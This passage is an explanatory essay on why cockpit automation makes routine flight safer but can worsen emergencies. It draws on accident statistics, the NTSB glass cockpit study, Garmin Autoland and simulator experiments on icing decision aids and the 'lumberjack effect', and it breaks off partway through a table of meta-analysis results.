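# Why aircraft automation helps in ordinary flight and can worsen emergencies

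## What flight-deck automation does, and the claim about emergencies

Flight-deck automation is any system that does part of a pilot's task of sensing, assessing, deciding or acting. The oldest kind is the autopilot, and the Boeing 247, an early airliner, flew with one in 1933. The newest kind is assistants that use artificial intelligence, but nearly all the automation on today's airliners still follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Crews shrank as the equipment improved. Transoceanic flights carried five crew members in the cockpit until the 1950s and now carry two, according to *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020). Airlines dropped the radio operator first, then the navigator in the 1970s, when inertial navigation systems came in, and the flight engineer in the 1980s.

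Crews use automation for about 90 per cent of flight time, according to an estimate by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, cited in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The report says automation contributes significantly to safety, but warns that pilots who usually fly with it can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they have to go back to flying by hand. Both can be true because of how pilots and machines divide the work.

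### One flight

Before leaving the gate, the pilots load a route, the aircraft's weight and a cruising altitude into the flight management system, an onboard computer. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) describes it as combining inputs from other systems to help the pilot control the aircraft's horizontal and vertical path. It may also manage thrust and track fuel flow. Its results are only as accurate as the data the crew typed in or uploaded.

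One pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path. The other, the pilot monitoring, watches the path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. Normally a pilot makes the takeoff by hand while the autothrottle sets engine power. The pilot follows the flight director, a cue on the main display that shows where to point the nose. US rules forbid using the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless the FAA has approved a lower height. Above that height, the pilot can switch on the autopilot to hold a heading and an altitude or follow the route in the flight management system.

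On many modern airliners, even hand flying is partly automatic. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers treat a movement of the stick as a command, for instance to roll at a certain rate, and use formulas called control laws to convert it into movements of the control surfaces. Some of these laws provide envelope protection, which stops the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), flying too fast, or pitching and banking beyond set limits, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

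During the climb, the crew begins to deal with modes, which are states of the autopilot or autothrottle that determine which targets it follows and how. In one common climb mode, the engines stay at a fixed power and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. In other modes, the autopilot holds the path and the autothrottle controls speed by changing the power. The displayed speed may be the same in both, but a pilot who believes the autothrottle is controlling speed will expect the engines to correct a loss of speed, and in the climb mode they will not. A short line of text on the display names the modes, and the FAA advises pilots to check it after every change they select. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) covers how manufacturers should show which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take effect when a condition is met.

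During cruise, alerting systems handle much of the monitoring. One system, called ECAM on Airbus aircraft and EICAS on those of other manufacturers, tracks the engines, hydraulics and electrics and shows the crew what has failed. The ground proximity warning system warns of rising terrain or an excessive rate of descent, and a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, warns of other aircraft. A suitably equipped aircraft can land itself at a suitably equipped airport, but airlines use automatic landing mostly in fog. Otherwise a pilot usually takes over during the approach and lands by hand.

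The pilots decide about weather, fuel and diversion, talk to air traffic control, and program and monitor the automation. They also take over when it fails. The US certification rule, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations), requires quick-disengagement buttons for the autopilot and autothrust within easy reach of each pilot, so a pilot can physically take over in a second. But the pilot may not be ready to do so, because the FAA notes that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually the takeoff and landing.

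Readiness depends on situation awareness, knowing what the aircraft and its systems are doing and what they will do next. A pilot is out of the loop after losing that awareness, or the practice that goes with it, because a system has been doing the task. Other duties can also draw a pilot's attention away from the flight. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes were likely. It dropped the rule after noticing that only one pilot was following the flight during the announcement.

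### The four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the functions that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing the action. Collision avoidance involves all four. TCAS acquires information by picking up signals from nearby aircraft, which it plots on a display. It analyses that information by calculating whether any of the aircraft is converging, and sounds a traffic alert if one is. If the threat persists, it chooses an action and tells the crew to climb or descend. Pilots usually execute the manoeuvre by hand, but on some newer airliners the autopilot can do it.

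The degree of automation depends on how many stages a system covers and how much it does at each. A traffic display alone has a low degree, and TCAS coupled to the autopilot has a high one. MITRE, a US research organisation, cites a five-step scale by Endsley and Kiris for automation within a stage. At the first step the human does everything. At the second the machine suggests, at the third it decides with the human's agreement, at the fourth it acts unless the human vetoes, and at the fifth it acts alone.

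Real cockpits fit such scales loosely. Pilots can fly with the autothrottle on and the autopilot off, or the other way round, so the FAA tells airlines not to define rigid levels between everything on and everything off. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that such models describe how operators of complex systems behave. The stages are still useful for describing what a given device does. We need experiments to find out whether a higher degree of automation leads to worse performance after a failure.

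### Where the claim came from

When microprocessors had just made it practical to automate most cockpit tasks, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be. They saw benefits in automation, citing an analysis of one large US airline in which a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise profits by 23 per cent. They also credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain after Congress required it in 1974, although its false alarms annoyed pilots. Even so, they suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone beyond the best level.

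A flight can be pictured as a set of nested control loops. In the innermost loop, the yaw damper suppresses a weaving oscillation that is usually too fast for a human to control, and crews are content to leave it alone. The next loops are steering and then navigation, and the outermost is the occasional large decision, such as where to divert. Boy puts the time scales of the inner loops at roughly half a second for control, fifteen seconds for guidance and a minute for navigation. The argument about automation concerns the loops where a human could do the work and might suddenly have to take over.

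Wiener and Curry also distinguished automation that controls the aircraft from automation that monitors the pilot, such as a warning system. An aircraft can have a lot of one and little of the other. When a machine controls the aircraft, the pilot has to monitor the machine, and they listed boredom, complacency and loss of competence among the drawbacks. They predicted that the insidious case would be an autopilot of intermediate reliability, which works well enough to win the crew's trust but still fails now and then. A very unreliable autopilot keeps its crew expecting faults and good at handling them, while a very reliable one seldom needs the crew.

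Their evidence was thin by later standards. They relied on accident reports and short newsletter items, and admitted that some items lacked the detail to show what had gone wrong. No accident report had yet listed lost flying skill as a factor, but training departments had noticed it. One airline doubled the en-route training time of copilots who moved from the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 to the older Boeing 707 to become captains, because good pilots had grown passive after as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011.

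Three years later Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, put the argument in general form in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants but takes some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates whatever can be specified and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. Those tasks include watching for the rare, hard situations that no one could write rules for and taking over when one occurs.

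Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. The ability to judge the size and timing of corrections suffers most. An operator who has only watched for a long time may overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth around its target. He then cannot easily tell whether the fault or his own inputs are causing the swings, and damping them adds to his work. She argued that because he takes over when something is wrong, he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, and is likely to have neither.

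Knowledge fades as well. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process, and that takes time. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over immediately has to act on minimal information.

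Operators cannot solve the problem by watching more closely, because vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when it stops working. Also, if the plant has a computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, no person can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

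Many industrial plants can shut down when something fails, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised by a person or a machine. For failures that leave a little time, Bainbridge proposed that operators gain more time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. For unknown faults, she proposed training in general strategies, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need a human to intervene.

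Bainbridge based this argument on what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention, not on accident counts, and the flying studies she cited had mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control in a busier cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot reported planning in less depth when the surrounding conditions were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest where the automation stops working and the crew must replace it, and weaker where the automation keeps flying while the crew deals with something else.

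### What the claim says

Automation aggravates an emergency if the outcome is worse than it would have been in the same emergency with less automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of older aircraft has ten emergencies in a million flights, and two end in accidents. A more automated fleet has two emergencies in a million flights, and one ends in an accident. Accidents have halved, but the share of emergencies that end in accidents has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. That rise does not prove aggravation, because the totals don't show which kinds of emergency remain. If the two remaining emergencies are the two that ended in accidents in the older fleet, automation has helped with those as well. If they are of a kind that the older crews always survived, automation has made them worse.

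The comparison also depends on what has gone wrong. Sometimes the automation itself fails. Wiener and Curry described a case in which the device that levels the aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned, the pilots did not notice, and the aircraft descended well below that altitude. A crew flying by hand would have been attending to the altitude. Some failures create the emergency. In 1979 a broken hose caused an automatic device on a Nord 262, a small twin-engined airliner, to shut off the thrust of a healthy engine's propeller just after takeoff. The crew then shut down the other engine, the aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. Without it there would have been no emergency that day, but that harm has to be weighed against the wrong shutdowns it prevented on other flights.

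Automation can also work as designed but with bad data. One crew aligning an inertial navigation system before departure entered a northern latitude when the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere. Neither the system nor the crew caught the error until after takeoff, and they had to turn back because they couldn't reset the system in flight. In cases like this, there may be no fault to trigger an alarm. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an article on an aviation safety website, adds that people tend to trust an entry once the machine has accepted it.

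Sometimes part of the aircraft fails while the automation keeps working. Less automation could easily make such an emergency worse, because the two pilots would have to fly by hand while they diagnosed the fault. Any harm from the automation comes from its alerts. SKYbrary uses the complex failure of an Airbus A380 in 2010, when an engine broke up after takeoff from Singapore, to illustrate how messages that are normally easy to understand can overwhelm a crew and distract them from flying.

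Finally, an emergency can arise when the equipment works but the crew misunderstands the automation. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 mismanaged a clear-weather approach to San Francisco, leaving the autothrottle holding the engines at idle. They did not notice, and the Boeing 777 lost speed and crashed short of the runway. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites US investigators' finding that the crew had not properly understood the aircraft's automation. With less automation, a pilot would have been setting the power by hand, which makes an idle engine harder to overlook.

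An accident can involve more than one of these cases. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet and began checking the bulb. The autopilot disengaged without their noticing, an altitude alert chimed, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the Everglades. The accident began with a small fault in the aircraft and became fatal because the crew wrongly believed the autopilot was still flying the aircraft at 2,000 feet.

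## What the accident record shows about benefit and harm

A single accident, such as the L-1011's descent into the Everglades, cannot show whether automation prevents more deaths than it causes. Accident rates help because they also count the flights on which nothing went wrong. They show clearly that flying has become much safer as automation has grown, but they are much weaker evidence of why, or of how crews fare once an emergency has begun.

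### Airliners by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* covers passenger and cargo jets from 1958 to 2025 and sorts them into four generations, largely by their cockpits. The first had dials and early autopilots, and the second had more elaborate autopilots and autothrottles. The third added electronic displays, flight management systems and better terrain warnings. The fourth has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. A "hull loss" is an accident that destroys the aircraft or leaves it too damaged to be worth repairing.

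| Generation | In service from | Example | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Boeing 707 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Boeing 727 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Boeing 757 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Airbus A320 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each rate is a ten-year average. The ten years end in 2025 for the third and fourth generations. For the first and second, they end when the generation's traffic dwindled, in about the early 1980s and the late 2000s. Many other things about aviation changed between these periods, so it is fairer to compare the third and fourth generations, whose rates cover the same decade. The third had about one fatal accident per 7 million flights, and the fourth had about one per 25 million.

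The difference between third- and fourth-generation jets is largest for loss of control in flight, which caused 32 per cent of fatal jet accidents over the past twenty years, more than any other category. In Airbus's data since 1958, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower for the fourth generation than for the third, and the rate of hull losses is 89 per cent lower. The fourth generation had no fatal accidents of this kind in the last ten years. Envelope protection is designed to prevent loss of control, but a sensor failure can switch it off just when the crew needs it.

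Automation may not account for the whole gap, because newer aircraft also have newer engines and structures, and the airlines that can afford them may train their pilots and maintain their fleets better. The operator matters a great deal. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, airlines based in Africa had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025, and those based in North Asia had 0.14. IATA counts costly damage as well as deaths, so these rates are not comparable with Airbus's, but the ratio between the two regions is almost forty to one, while the ratio between Airbus's third and fourth generations is less than four to one.

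The pattern across types of accident gives some reason to credit the technology. Better airlines should have fewer accidents of every type, whereas envelope protection should reduce loss-of-control accidents in particular. Loss-of-control accidents were 91 per cent less frequent in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation aircraft, while fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, were 60 per cent less frequent. This is suggestive at best, since airlines could also have improved their training in stall recovery more than in landing.

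Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its own aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Fatal accidents are so few that how they are classified affects the rate. The fourth generation made about 21 million flights in 2025, its busiest year, so it made at most 210 million in the decade. At 0.04 per million flights, that means about nine fatal accidents at most. Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in India in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. It places the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after automation acted on false data, in the third generation. Counting all three accidents in the fourth generation would raise its rate to roughly 0.06, still less than half the third generation's.

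IATA, which counts both jets and turboprops, recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board. The year 2025 was only the second, after 2020, with no accidents involving loss of control in flight. Fatal accidents are so few that one year's figures mean little, and two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths. The longer trend is more informative. The rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one per 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

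Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. The audited airlines' management may not explain the whole difference. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) notes that unaudited airlines fly mainly turboprops, and turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.03 for jets. Because aircraft type and audit status are correlated, neither IATA's rates nor Airbus's can fully separate their effects.

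### Light aircraft with glass cockpits

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, attempted a closer comparison in *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010). A glass cockpit replaces separate dials with computer screens, which usually combine flight instruments, navigation, autopilot controls and monitoring of the aircraft's systems. Glass cockpits spread very quickly in light aircraft, and by 2006 more than 90 per cent of new piston-engined light aeroplanes had them. The NTSB wanted to test whether the change would make flying safer.

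Investigators compared single-engined aircraft of the same makes and models, all built between 2002 and 2006, some with cockpit screens and some with dials. Age and airframe therefore differed much less than they do in comparisons of airliners. The investigators counted accidents from 2002 to 2008 and calculated rates per flight hour for 2006 and 2007, using an FAA survey of how much owners flew. Summaries of the results include the Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* and flight instructor Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

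| | Conventional dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 141 | 125 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 23 | 39 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 16% | 31% |
| All accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

The total accident rate was about the same in both groups, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with glass. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA, explains the difference by how the aircraft were used. Flying schools used the aircraft with dials more, for short flights with many takeoffs and landings. Accidents during takeoff and landing are common but often mild, because the aircraft is slow. Owners used the glass aircraft for longer trips and spent more time in cloud or poor visibility, where accidents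 are more likely to kill. According to Trescott, the average trip was 96 miles for glass aircraft and 25 miles for the others. The higher fatal rate is also what critics of automation would predict, and when a Board member asked whether the aircraft or the mission explained the difference, a staff member replied that he couldn't say for sure.

The glass aircraft had higher fatal rates by day and by night, in good weather and in bad, and on personal and business flights. On instructional flights the two groups had equally low rates. No single difference in how the aircraft were used therefore explains the gap, though several together might. The pilots of the glass aircraft that crashed were also more experienced on the whole and more likely to have an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud, so poor general flying skill is a less likely explanation. Some of them may still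 have been new to the screens. The records can't rule this out because they counted hours flown in a model without distinguishing between cockpits.

Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* criticised both the data and the comparison. Only 24.7 per cent of owners of conventional aircraft and 33 per cent of owners of glass aircraft answered the survey that supplied the flight hours. The magazine preferred to compare similar trips, and found 1.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours on personal and business flights in glass aircraft and 1.89 in private aviation as a whole. But the wider fleet includes much older aircraft, so this comparison lacks the matching that made the Board's study useful. The rates also have a large margin of error because fatal accidents were rare in both groups.

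A reader commenting on Trescott's article raised another problem with blaming the mission. Good screens may encourage pilots to set out on trips they would have cancelled if they had only dials. If so, the equipment causes part of the extra exposure to bad weather, and adjusting for that exposure would hide some of the harm. The study cannot show how many owners flew more boldly because of the screens and how many bought the screens because they already planned to fly long trips.

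A glass cockpit can also directly worsen an emergency. Near Luna, New Mexico, in April 2007, something blocked the intake of an aircraft's pitot tube, which measures air pressure to work out airspeed. With dials, the pilot would have lost only the airspeed indicator. On the screens, airspeed, altitude and rate of climb disappeared, and the pilot saw only a message that the air data computer had failed, with no indication of the cause or whether it could be corrected in flight. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers describe such failures in their manuals and that the FAA require training suited to each type of display. Airline pilots already had to qualify on each type of aircraft, but private pilots could move to a new glass cockpit with no mandatory training in that equipment, which limits how far the study's findings apply to airliners.

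A 2012 follow-up also found no safety benefit. According to Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*, the Air Safety Institute examined 20,000 piston-engined aircraft and found that the newer glass models had higher accident rates during takeoffs, landings and go-arounds. The institute's parent, the pilots' association AOPA, pointed out that most accidents happen in daylight and good visibility, when a pilot has the least use for a moving map, and that nobody can count the pilots who used the screens to escape from cloud.

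### Automation that works in an emergency

Automated warnings have more clearly helped airliners avoid controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a working aircraft under the pilots' control hits the ground, water or an obstacle. The terrain awareness and warning system, the successor to the ground proximity warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns the crew of high ground ahead. According to Airbus, the share of jet flights by aircraft with this system and a flight management system rose from 68 to 99 per cent over twenty years, while the rate of fatal terrain accidents fell by 94 per cent. The warnings may not explain the whole decline, because crews also gained better navigation displays. These accidents still happen outside the jet fleet, and IATA recorded a turboprop accident of this kind in 2025 that killed 48 people.

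A terrain warning depends on the pilot to pull up, but automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on F-16 fighters, can do it for the pilot. Fighter pilots can pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or fix their attention on a target while the ground approaches. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain. If a collision is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control. It waits until almost the last moment, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Earlier intervention would annoy pilots, as false alarms from the first terrain warnings did.

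In 2019, the avionics manufacturer Garmin introduced Autoland for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. When a pilot or passenger presses a button, it flies the aircraft to an airport and lands. Autoland can also start itself. According to The Air Current, one trigger is prolonged use of Emergency Descent Mode, another Garmin function, which automatically takes the aircraft to a lower altitude when cabin pressure is abnormally low.

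Automation apparently helped in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. At that height, a person without extra oxygen can think clearly for only minutes. The FAA told Good Morning America (2025) that the aircraft lost communication with air traffic control. Garmin's Autoland system took over, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to a Garmin statement in King Air Magazine, this was the first real emergency Autoland had handled from start to finish.

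The aircraft's automated messages indicated that the pilots were incapacitated, but they were not. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had chosen to leave the system engaged as a "conservative judgment". The damage to the aircraft cannot have been great, because AIN (2025) reported that it flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, a height at which people can breathe without a pressurised cabin. Two conscious pilots might well have landed it themselves, so the event shows that Autoland can handle a complete emergency, but not that it saved anyone. Autoland also misinformed controllers about the crew's condition, though this did no harm.

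Each of these systems handles an emergency that designers could describe in advance, using measurements the aircraft already makes, and for which one response is nearly always right. The response is to climb when the aircraft is near the ground, and to land somewhere suitable when the pilot is incapacitated, so nobody has to diagnose the problem. Bainbridge's argument about the tasks left over for the human applies to the remaining emergencies, for which designers could not write such a rule.

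### How total risk can fall while emergencies get worse

The two halves of the claim about automation are compatible because ordinary flights vastly outnumber emergencies. Let *p* be the share of flights that have an emergency. Let *b* be the fatal risk that automation removes from an ordinary flight and *c* the fatal risk that it adds to a flight with an emergency. A share 1 − *p* of flights gains *b*, and a share *p* loses *c*. Automation therefore lowers the total risk if

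(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, which is the same as *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

In an invented example, automation cuts the risk of a fatal accident on an ordinary flight from 2 per million to 0.2 per million. One flight in 10,000 has an emergency, and automation raises the chance that such a flight ends in deaths from 0.5 per cent to 1 per cent. Over 100 million flights, automation would reduce fatal accidents on ordinary flights from about 200 to 20 and increase those in emergencies from 50 to 100, so the total would fall from about 250 to 120.

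| Invented example, per 100 million flights | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents on ordinary flights | 200 | 20 |
| Fatal accidents in emergencies | 50 | 100 |
| All fatal accidents | 250 | 120 |
| Share that began as emergencies | 20% | 83% |

Total risk falls from 2.5 to 1.2 per million flights, although twice as many emergencies end in deaths. An analyst who looks only at the totals will conclude that automation has halved the risk and may not notice that emergencies have become deadlier. Because five out of every six accidents in the automated fleet result from an emergency, an investigator who reads those accident reports may well conclude that automation is dangerous.

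In this example *b* is 1.8 per million and *c* is 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 per million. Dividing 1.8 by 5,001.8 gives about 0.00036, so automation does more good than harm as long as fewer than about one flight in 2,800 has an emergency. A rate of one in 10,000 is well below that threshold.

As ordinary flying gets safer, automation can offset less added risk in emergencies, because it cannot remove more ordinary risk than there is. Suppose the same fleet had started with an ordinary risk of only 0.2 per million and automation cut it to 0.02. That is still a 90 per cent reduction, but *b* is now 0.18 per million, and the break-even point moves to about one emergency in 28,000 flights. At one emergency in 10,000 flights, total risk would rise from 0.7 to about 1.0 per million.

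The formula also wrongly assumes that emergencies are equally common with and without automation. Terrain warnings and envelope protection prevent some emergencies, but other devices cause them, like the one that shut off thrust from a working engine on the Nord 262. If automation in the first example also halved the number of emergencies, the total would fall to 0.7 per million flights, and no more people would die in emergencies than before, assuming each accident killed the same number. If it made emergencies more than about 2.3 times as common, the gain would disappear.

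The published rates combine ordinary flights and emergencies, so they don't give *b* and *c* separately. The value of *p* also depends on how an emergency is defined. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), in the Air Line Pilots Association's magazine, cites cockpit observations suggesting that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. If every malfunction counts as an emergency, *p* is large, but *c* must be very small, because most malfunctions are harmless. A narrower definition gives a smaller *p* and a larger *c*, so estimates of the two need to use the same definition.

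### What the record cannot show

Accident records leave out the accidents that automation prevented. If a terrain warning prompts a crew to climb, there is at most an incident report, and nobody can be sure that the pilots would not have seen the mountain anyway. The records also leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) observed that the industry collects large amounts of data on failures and very little on the behaviour that makes routine flights succeed. Human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of accidents, and some people use that figure to argue for smaller crews or none, but it doesn't measure how often people prevented an accident.

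The ALPA article calculates that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The calculation appears to start from 629,000 flights per jet accident between 2007 and 2016. Twenty per cent of those flights is about 126,000, and dividing that by 0.8 gives 157,000, because human error contributes to about 80 per cent of accidents. But this is a count of malfunctions that pilots managed, not accidents they prevented. Many of the malfunctions would not have caused an accident anyway, and the automation may have handled part of the rest. The number of accidents that pilots prevent is unknown, but it is probably far smaller.

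In the FAA-sponsored study *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) examined 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome. They argued that investigators who work backwards from a crash tend to find fault with the pilots, because pilots are often the last line of defence, and that statistics built on such investigations give a "highly biased view" of what pilots do. They concluded that pilots contribute most distinctively by recognising when a procedure does not fit and by solving problems that nobody foresaw.

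In July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. Helped by an instructor pilot travelling as a passenger, the crew found that they could partly steer by giving the two wing engines different amounts of power. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft hit the runway, overturned and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived. Other DC-10 pilots who tried the manoeuvre in a simulator could not control the aircraft precisely, and the NTSB concluded that airlines could not train crews for it.

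The 14 accidents have the reverse of the selection problem that Sarter and colleagues criticised. They were chosen because pilots had prevented a worse outcome, so they cannot show how often pilots succeed when automation fails. The study also compares five accidents in which both engines failed, with very different outcomes. It attributes the differences partly to what the crews did, but the circumstances also differed.

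Investigators do not always publish what they learn from an accident. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations. In Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, the share was 19 per cent. An accident without a published report still counts towards the accident rate, but people outside the investigation cannot tell whether automation caused it, worsened it or played no part.

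## Controlled tests of the trade-off

Experimenters can give different crews the same emergency with different amounts of automation, and can choose when the automation fails. Their results therefore come closer than accident rates to measuring the risk that automation adds to an emergency. But people in a simulator know something is likely to go wrong, and many experiments use students instead of professionals.

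### An icing aid that was sometimes wrong

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and either may stall as a result. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. In a tailplane stall the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. Pilots have little to help them tell the two apart. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93 per cent of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot always see the tailplane.

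Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested an aid for this problem with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing. Nine pilots had no aid. Nine had a status display, which showed whether the ice was affecting the wing or the tailplane. The other nine had a command display, which also recommended a response. In terms of the four stages, the status display stopped at analysis, and the command display went on to choose an action. The experimenters made the aid wrong on some approaches and also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

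Both displays helped pilots handle the ice better than pilots without an aid when the aid was right, but pilots did worse than those without one when it was wrong. The loss was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes this mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means following a system's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, despite contrary evidence.

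Wrong advice led to worse results than either right advice or no advice. Some of the pilots who received it would presumably have handled the ice properly without it, so the advice added to the danger rather than merely failing to reduce it.

An aid like this may still be worth having, depending on how often it is wrong and how much harm each error does. The figures below are invented.

| Stalls per 100 icing encounters (invented) | No aid | Status display | Command display |
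|---|---|---|---|
| When the aid is right | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| When the aid is wrong | 30 | 45 | 70 |

With these numbers, the status display does more good than harm if it is wrong less than half the time, and the command display if it is wrong less than a third of the time. The command display is better than the status display only if it is wrong in fewer than one encounter in six. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the command display would lead to 13 stalls per 100 encounters, compared with 16.5 for the status display.

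Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume perfect reliability. The example shows that this standard could be too strict for an aid with a known, low error rate. But designers seldom know the error rate in conditions they did not foresee, and the command display does the most damage when it is wrong.

Bragg and colleagues, who were developing the real aid, tested its accuracy in 230 simulated flights. It used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to estimate how badly ice was affecting the aircraft. The error in this estimate exceeded 1 per cent of the difference between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one only 0.31 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed this accuracy mainly to a simulated measurement of forces on the control surfaces, which might be less accurate on a real aircraft. They simulated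 only steady, level flight with ice on both the wing and the tailplane, so the test did not show how often the network would confuse wing ice with tailplane ice.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a way to reduce the harm. They gave an icing aid to two groups of 15 instructor pilots. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, which is not enough to tell when the aid is wrong. The other group also saw a continually updated estimate of how far to rely on it, and had fewer stalls.

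### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, one of the psychologists behind the four-stage model, and his colleagues proposed that the pattern is general. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree that a lumberjack fells. Under this "lumberjack effect", the higher the degree of automation, the better the performance while the automation works and the worse the performance when it fails.

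In 2014 Wickens and colleagues tested the prediction with a meta-analysis, combining the results of 18 earlier experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as process control, air traffic control and drone supervision. The tasks had no common scale, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, with fully manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the systems by results, with ties where the difference was not statistically significant.

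They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every pair of systems is in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair is in the opposite order, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. For example, if an experiment compared three systems and only the most automated one gave significantly better results, tau is about +0.82.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
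|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
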